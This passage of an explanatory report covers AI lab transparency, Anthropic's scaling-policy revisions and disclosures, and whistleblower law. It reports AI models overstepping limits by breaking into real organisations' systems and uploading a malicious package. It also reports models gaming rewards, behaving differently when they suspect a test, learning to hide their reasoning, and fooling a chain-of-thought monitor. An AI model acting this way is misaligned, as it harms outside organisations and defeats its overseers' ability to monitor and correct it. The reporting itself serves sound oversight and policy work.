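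Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible organisations and useful questions, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it and other companies had agreed to independent assessments, and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the pledge, though he hoped the programme would lead to fuller access. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise".

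OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

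Ahmad's description and the critics' can both be accurate. Apollo can query unfinished versions of a model and see how OpenAI rewarded it in training, which few outsiders have been able to do. But its evaluators can reportedly speak only to approved people about agreed subjects, which is not employee-like access in the ordinary sense. On these terms, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

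OpenAI and Anthropic look more alike when the comparison includes all of Anthropic's evaluators. Apollo's right to publish is broader than SecureBio's and, apart from the rule on attestations, resembles that of Anthropic's middle tier. OpenAI has no evaluator with METR's position at Anthropic. It could create one without giving up its right to redact, because Altman's pledge was about what evaluators could see inside the company, not what they could tell people outside it.

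## Anthropic's admissions and resignations in 2026

Anthropic lets METR publicly dispute the company's redactions, and it publishes accounts of many of its own failures. In 2026 it wrote that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, that its bioweapon filters had missed some conversations for eleven months, and that its models had broken into real companies' systems without anyone noticing at the time. Two researchers who resigned that year, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, revealed far less about the company's failures than the company did.

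### The commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

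Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do separately from those it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety targets, which it described as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

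Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Second, it said that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had called security against the most capable states' top-priority attacks "currently not possible".

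The competitive argument for dropping a pause is that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the same systems anyway. Anthropic said it had rejected the dishonest alternative of keeping the old wording and defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. A pause that depends on having a lead is least likely when the race is closest, because if two developers are level and each will stop only when it is ahead, neither stops, however dangerous their models become. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses".

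In its announcement, Anthropic assessed the old policy's failures at length but never used the word "pause". Readers who wanted to know what had happened to the commitment to pause had to compare the old and new policies or rely on journalists.

Later revisions were easier to miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, after four in the policy's first 20 months. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected to version 3.3, which changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help an attacker, but now it must be able to replace scarce human experts, which is harder. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the model's system card, and Mowshowitz thought "revision" was the honest word.

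### Releases on uncertain tests

Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The company's tests of autonomous AI research could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next threshold, and Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it relied on a survey of its employees to go ahead. The employees worked with both models and junior engineers, so they were well placed to judge whether a model could do a junior engineer's job. But if they had said yes, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which it had left largely undefined. Mowshowitz agreed with the release, but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

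In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period, and that outside tests were consistent with this. METR (2026), which did some of those tests, reported that it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a budget. METR wrote that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only Anthropic's would probably find the outside tests more reassuring than METR intended.

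The company was more open about its test of the model's behaviour. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through nearly 2,000 simulated scenarios, and the model tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than two of its predecessors. Anthropic admitted that the model often seemed to suspect it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It released the model anyway, and said that nobody yet knows how to design tests that catch every failure before launch.

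An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't, and that it is suspicious in 80% of tests but only 20% of real tasks. The rates are then:

Tests: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Real use: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

The tests would understate the problem by a factor of nearly three. A newer model could also improve its score simply by becoming more suspicious.

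Anthropic also acknowledged a tradeoff between helpfulness and refusal. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic relied on separate filters to compensate. It set them cautiously against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions) while it worked on making them block fewer harmless requests. Engineers at every large developer have to make this choice, but it is unusual for a developer to describe it so clearly in public.

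### The break-ins and the August post

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its other models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

All three incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

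Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, involving the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and has confirmed that the disclosure prompted it. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, went well beyond the misconfiguration, admitting that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence where it needed several and that its monitoring had neglected tests, particularly those run by partners. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (tasks paired with a way of scoring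 the result) for several weeks, and some were still on hold when it published the post.

The post also describes training problems that began before anyone knew about the break-ins. A badly designed training environment can reward a model for cheating, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally trained models on their chains of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Staff had sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

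To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could do so. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The released models did not misbehave to the same degree, and Anthropic concluded that its work on the environments was a major reason. The experiment shows that training heavily on flawed environments can produce severe misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure how much worse the released models would have been without the repairs.

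Some of the repairs slowed Anthropic down. In February it had thrown away three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after it noticed the model gaming its rewards. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In both cases Anthropic gave up progress for safety, though it reported this itself.

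In September Anthropic corrected its July account. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew its July interpretation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

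Anthropic had tested that belief by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but continued its attack. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. The July account had therefore understated both the number of incidents and how badly the models had behaved. Haste is a good explanation, because Anthropic published within a week of starting its review. A slower investigation might have been more accurate, but other developers and the companies running such tests would have had to wait longer for the warning.

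Two of the September admissions concern weaknesses that Anthropic had not yet fully fixed. The company said its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### What Sharma and Coxon said

Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the month of the new scaling policy. In a public letter he warned that the world was in peril and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision in which Anthropic had overridden its values, or the pressure that had led it to do so. He planned to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", but also to "become invisible" for a while. PC Gamer mocked the letter's vagueness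 and joked, without evidence, that perhaps his shares had just vested.

Sharma's letter names no decision, so readers can't tell whether he was describing a particular release, the new scaling policy or an ordinary frustration of working at a large company. The timing suggests the policy but doesn't confirm it. Confidentiality may have kept him from giving details, but it would not have stopped him from criticising something Anthropic had published, since the company had dropped its default non-disparagement terms in 2024.

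On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His lack of a stake in the company counters the suspicion that talk of extinction is meant to advertise the technology's power. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they gave him little reason to exaggerate because he criticised both companies.

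He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about the future, saying that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. His statement that he had seen no compromise counts in Anthropic's favour, because he had given up his shares and was trying to raise the alarm. But four months is a short time, and he may not have been in the meetings where such compromises would happen.

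Coxon said little about what anyone should do, as Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune. This makes his warning harder to act on, though not wrong. He also did not say which step of oversight he expected Anthropic to skip first.

Anthropic had already accepted part of Coxon's argument. In its post of 31 August, eight days before his announcement, it said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Coxon and the company therefore agreed about the race but disagreed about whether someone who fears it should keep working at a company taking part.

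### Whether Anthropic chose its admissions

Anthropic's record could mean that people there are fairly free to discuss what goes wrong. It could also mean that the company chooses which failures to discuss, when, and in what words. The dates of some admissions help to compare these explanations.

| What Anthropic disclosed | When it happened | When Anthropic published it | What led to publication |
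|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests that could not rule out a threshold | February 2026 | February 2026 | The release of Opus 4.6 |
| Bioweapon filters off in contractors' chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | A regular Risk Report |
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | September 2026 | Preparations for METR's inquiry |

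Anthropic's disclosure that it ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters is the best evidence of its candour, because an outsider could hardly have discovered the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described it as the most serious matter in the August Risk Report. But Anthropic disclosed it four months after the gap ended, in the fourth section of a 186-page document, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Most press coverage led instead with the finding that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

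The Risk Report exists because of the same policy revision that weakened the commitment to pause. A company that must publish every few months has less choice about when to admit a failure, though it still chooses the wording. OpenAI's disclosure had a similar effect in the case of the break-ins. It gave Anthropic a reason to look for them and probably made admitting them less embarrassing, because Anthropic was no longer the only developer whose models had attacked someone. Anthropic hadn't disclosed the break-ins earlier because its staff hadn't found them.

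Some of the admissions also support Anthropic's positions. If nobody can reliably test for danger, that supports the coordinated slowdown the company wants. In February, the same point was also an argument for replacing fixed thresholds with looser goals. Anthropic may be right in both cases, but it had less reason to hide a weakness when admitting it helped its argument.

The August post describes faulty systems and procedures, but doesn't mention anyone arguing against a model's release. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted in 2025 that some of its testers had felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o before launch. Anthropic would find it harder to disclose a dispute like that than a misconfigured server, because people would ask who overruled whom.

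An outside inquiry could distinguish a company that publishes what it knows from one that selects. METR's agreement to investigate the break-ins gives it access to transcripts beyond the period in which they happened, and lets employees share confidential information. Suppose that such an inquiry finds 20 serious problems and checks internal records to see which ones Anthropic already knew about:

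| | If Anthropic is open | If Anthropic is selective |
|---|---|---|
| Already published | 12 | 6 |
| Known inside but unpublished | 1 | 10 |
| Unknown to Anthropic | 7 | 4 |
| Share of known problems published | 92% | 38% |

The numbers are invented. The last row matters most, because a company can't be blamed for hiding a problem it hadn't found. The investigators would also need to know when staff learned of each problem, since some may be awaiting a repair. They would have to search for problems independently, because if they followed only Anthropic's leads, they would mostly find what it was willing to publish. Former employees could help by naming a serious failure that Anthropic knew about and left out of its reports, but neither Sharma nor Coxon did.

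An outside finding has already led to one disagreement. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a METR report estimating that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic nevertheless judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, while Mowshowitz thought it had. Anthropic's judgement is defensible because METR's central estimate is just below the doubling mentioned in the company's September card, but the upper end of the range is well above it. METR was able to publish an estimate that was awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided what to conclude from it.

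## What whistleblower law protects

Engineers must accept a developer's confidentiality terms to get the job, and few can change the wording, whereas METR negotiates with developers over what it may publish about them. If those terms forbid an engineer from reporting a danger, only the law can override them. Whistleblower laws do this for protected disclosures, but each law limits who may report, on what subject and to whom.

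### California's SB 53

The United States has no general whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, has this limit, so it does not protect an engineer who warns that a legal model is dangerous.

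The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, closed part of this gap in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Companies seldom publish how much computing they use, so others may also qualify.

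SB 53 lets "covered employees" report a danger even if the company has broken no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that leads to injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading of the definition would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. An engineer who tunes a chatbot's tone may well not be covered under either reading.

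SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red teaming and safety evaluations. Legislators removed contractors from the bill when they amended it, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

A covered employee can report information that gives reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also report a breach of the same act's transparency rules. These rules require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Under section 1102.5, employees who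 aren't covered can also report breaches of these rules.

The employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, outside evaluators and researchers at other companies are not on the list.

### How large a danger must be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

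- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an employee would struggle to use it to report a military use like the ones that troubled DeepMind's staff.

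The threshold depends on the size of one event, which can differ greatly from the harm an engineer expects. Three invented risks show the effect, assuming that nobody is injured apart from those who die:

| Invented risk | Expected deaths | Deaths in one incident | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance that a model acting alone attacks a hospital network and kills 1,000 people | 10 | 1,000 | Yes, if a 1% chance is "material" |
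| A near-certainty that a model acting alone attacks a clinic and kills 40 people | 40 | 40 | No |
| A chatbot that contributes to 200 suicides over a year, in separate conversations | 200 | 1 | No |

SB 53 does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so employees have to guess whether a risk qualifies before deciding whether to report it. The Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and uncertain bar will deter people from reporting. It notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

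A high bar for protection keeps ordinary disagreements about a product from overriding confidentiality, and a company can argue that most lesser harms are already illegal or will become so. But AI engineers often learn of a risk before anyone can estimate its size, which is when a report would be most useful.

### The internal channel and the remedies

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who reports monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report, so directors hear about warnings that managers might have preferred to keep to themselves.

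Employees can use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reports a weakly supported suspicion could lose their anonymity and then their job, and have no claim under this part of the law. The Institute for Law & AI says that a company can probably work out who made a report when few people are allowed to make one, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying.

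Under SB 53, an employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a report contributed to a dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee would probably win, because 65% is likely to fall short of clear and convincing evidence. They would lose if they had to prove that they would have kept the job without the report, because that is only 35% likely.

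Retaliation is very hard to prove without such a rule. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof could help someone in her position only if their reports concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and many disputes about product launches involve neither.

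A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, award legal fees to an employee who wins, and consider whether the company's conduct will frighten other staff. The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every 11 minutes. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is $1 million.

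### Four concerns under the SB 53 test

The results below assume that the flattering GPT-4o update, Meta's leaderboard entry, OpenAI's Astra design and the attack on Hugging Face all happened at frontier developers in California after SB 53 took effect, and that a covered employee reported each one to the Attorney General. They are analysis, not legal advice, and a court might read the law differently.

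| Concern | On the publicly known facts | What would clearly bring it within SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users | Outside | The developer released a substantially modified frontier model without the required report |
| A leaderboard entry by a version that the public can't use | Outside | The developer tested such a version for catastrophic risks and presented the results as those of the released model |
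| A design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read | Doubtful | The developer had promised in its framework to keep reasoning readable, and broke the promise |
| An agent that breaks into outside systems | Probably covered | Evidence that a similar attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage |

Flattery doesn't meet the test because it harms users one at a time and isn't among the three kinds of conduct in the definition. An employee in any job could still report the update under section 1102.5 if they thought it broke consumer-protection law.

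The leaderboard entry may have misled people choosing a model, but it endangered nobody. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework. An employee might have more success with securities law if the claim had misled investors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought charges against two investment advisers over it. Choosing a flattering version for a leaderboard is a subtler exaggeration, and the employee would need to show that investors had reason to care.

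A design that hides reasoning is harder to classify, because the employee has to identify a "specific" danger, and a general loss of oversight may not be enough. Evidence that a model was evading its developer's control would help the employee's case. Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, and OpenAI says most of its worrying results for Astra came from such tests.

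Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak and Balesni partly over how they dealt with outsiders, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood Research. If either man also warned his managers about a catastrophic risk, that warning could be protected. A court would then have to decide whether the warning contributed to his dismissal.

The break-in is the strongest case of the four because the list includes cyberattacks without human oversight. No public account puts the damage to Hugging Face near $1 billion, but the employee has to show a foreseeable risk. Somebody who had watched hundreds of agents escape a test and attack a real company could reasonably fear that the next target would be a hospital or a payment system.

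An employee who had predicted the escape would have a weaker claim to protection. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. Breaking into a computer is also a crime, so employees might rely on section 1102.5. But lawyers could dispute whether a company commits the crime when its agent attacks without instructions.

### Lawful tradeoffs and broken promises

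SB 53 protects employees who report a broken commitment more readily than those who report a bad decision. A company may lawfully make its model somewhat less candid to win user approval, or make the model's reasoning somewhat harder to read to improve performance. But if the company's framework contains a commitment on either point, an employee can report a breach without estimating how many people might die.

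The wording of the framework can therefore decide whether the law protects someone. Suppose a company promises not to use a model internally until staff have measured how well they can monitor it. An employee who knows the company skipped the measurement has a clear violation to report. If the company had written that it "considers monitorability when making decisions", the same employee would have almost nothing to report. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks, particularly since the state can penalize a company for breaking a precise one.

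California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it manages certain risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) warn in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that nobody can enforce a company's voluntary commitments without a legal requirement. SB 53 makes the commitments in a company's framework enforceable, but the company can still choose a low standard.

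### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A report to California's Attorney General may never reach the public, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, with details anonymised and combined. The Attorney General may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

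This confidentiality lets an engineer tell an official how a safeguard fails without teaching attackers to defeat it, which answers one of the main objections to whistleblowing. But reporting to an official works only if the official can act on the report. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. Cortese and colleagues describe a Microsoft engineer who told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board in 2024 that an image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes.

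SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who gives up on regulators and goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also protects only reports to a regulator. It bars anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. This is why whistleblowers took their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the SEC. The rule applies to both public and private companies, but it covers a safety problem only if it is also a securities problem, such as a company hiding a serious flaw from its investors.

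Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects reports on a wider range of subjects and does not require a minimum number of casualties. Workers can disclose information if they reasonably believe that it shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a cover-up of one of these, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Section 43J voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent such a disclosure.

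DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but section 43J doesn't affect the rest of the ban. A researcher who merely thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is unwise would need another argument against the clause.

British workers can sometimes take a protected disclosure to the press. They must reasonably believe it is substantially true, act reasonably in the circumstances, and not be acting for personal gain. Usually they must also have already reported the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

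The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. As with section 1102.5, the report has to concern a breach of the law. An engineer could report a developer for failing to assess the systemic risks of a very capable model, as the AI Act requires, but not for making a lawful choice that the engineer considers reckless.

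### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Like SB 53, the bill would protect people who warn of a substantial and specific danger, but the danger would not have to result from a catastrophic risk. The bill would also cover threats to national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the standard of substantial and specific danger for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. According to The Legal 500, the bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors but would not pay rewards.

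This standard would change the results for some of the four concerns. A flattering chatbot that worsened users' delusions could be a substantial danger to public health without killing 50 people at once. The Legal 500 gives such "sycophancy spirals" as an example of the harm that makes protection necessary. An employee could report a break-in without having to foresee $1 billion in damage. Reporting the leaderboard entry would remain unprotected unless the entry broke a federal law. The employee worried about readable reasoning would still have to name a specific danger.

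Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November 2026, when The Legal 500 described it as pending. The Senate had referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, whose chair received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

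If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. That won't necessarily hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

Another federal proposal could weaken California's SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package before the House of Representatives that would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The draft package contained its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on employees would depend on whether those stayed in the final law and how they compared with California's.

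### The companies' own policies

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, three months after the complaint to the SEC became public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found the policy quite general, with few specific guarantees for employees who use it. Most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them, so a general assurance may not persuade them to risk reporting a concern.

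Transformer also criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. In-house lawyers are well suited to receiving reports because they know which disclosures the law protects and how to keep an investigation confidential, but their duty is to the company. An employee who tells them about a serious failure can't be sure whether they will try to get it fixed or focus on protecting the company from a legal claim.

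Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy in late 2025, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already let staff report possible breaches of that policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who also approved decisions to train and release models. Anthropic promised to protect staff who made reports from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. These promises covered fewer subjects than a general whistleblowing policy would, but they gave staff a specific person to report to and a way to bypass that person. The criticism of OpenAI's legal channel suggests that both are useful.

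According to Transformer, executives fear that broad protection would make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, but it had criticised the whistleblower provisions of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which defined employees more broadly. The fear of leaks is a good reason to limit what staff may tell the press, but not to keep internal reporting channels weak, because an internal report reveals nothing to competitors.

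Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative and co-wrote the article on Congress, wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer wrote about it. The number of reports would be hard to interpret, since a company with few reports may have few problems or frightened staff. But the outcomes would show employees whether earlier reports had led to any changes, without revealing confidential details. Koch said an AI company he declined to name had responded to his campaign for more openness with a cease-and-desist letter.

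## What interviews with AI practitioners show

The disputes at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic became public because someone leaked, resigned or sued, or because a company decided to explain itself. They are a poor guide to what usually happens at these companies, because an engineer who loses an argument about a launch and goes back to work leaves no public record. Researchers who interview practitioners in confidence can hear from some of the people who never made the news.

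Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021) asked people who worked on fairness and accountability what helped or hindered them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) spoke mainly to staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Rismani and colleagues interviewed people who assessed social and ethical risks. Malone-Gawu (*Beyond the Algorithm*, doctoral dissertation, 2025) asked practitioners about their experience of AI bias.

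| Study | Participants | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 professionals with projects on responsible AI | Semi-structured interviews, then a workshop at a machine learning conference | It predates ChatGPT, and everyone interviewed worked on responsible AI |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies | Interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, plus about 40 hours at talks and other events | Many of those contacted declined |
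| Rismani and colleagues | 30 practitioners at six companies, two of them engineers | Interviews of about an hour, June to August 2022 | The interviewer was affiliated with Google Research, and the first candidates came from the authors' own knowledge of the field |
| Malone-Gawu | Nine practitioners who build, manage or govern AI systems | Semi-structured interviews and documents | The sample is very small, and the subject is bias |

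None of the four interview studies was designed to examine people who tune chatbots at a leading AI company. The first three are also dated for this industry, since their interviews took place before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

### Launches, metrics and personal risk

Rakova and colleagues found that misaligned incentives were among the most common problems, along with a lack of accountability and poorly informed tradeoffs over performance. For example, an employee may ask for another week of testing because they believe in the tests and are responsible for requesting them, while the team wants to launch on time and the company wants the revenue. Companies usually dealt with a problem only after outside pressure. Workshop participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a decision.

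Most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described product teams as agreeable, and one said everyone was happy to help. But senior managers had not given the ethics staff the authority or resources to get their recommendations adopted. Anything that might delay a launch could go unaddressed, and the staff struggled to quantify the benefits of their work in companies that set goals by metrics. OpenAI's testers had a similar problem quantifying their doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

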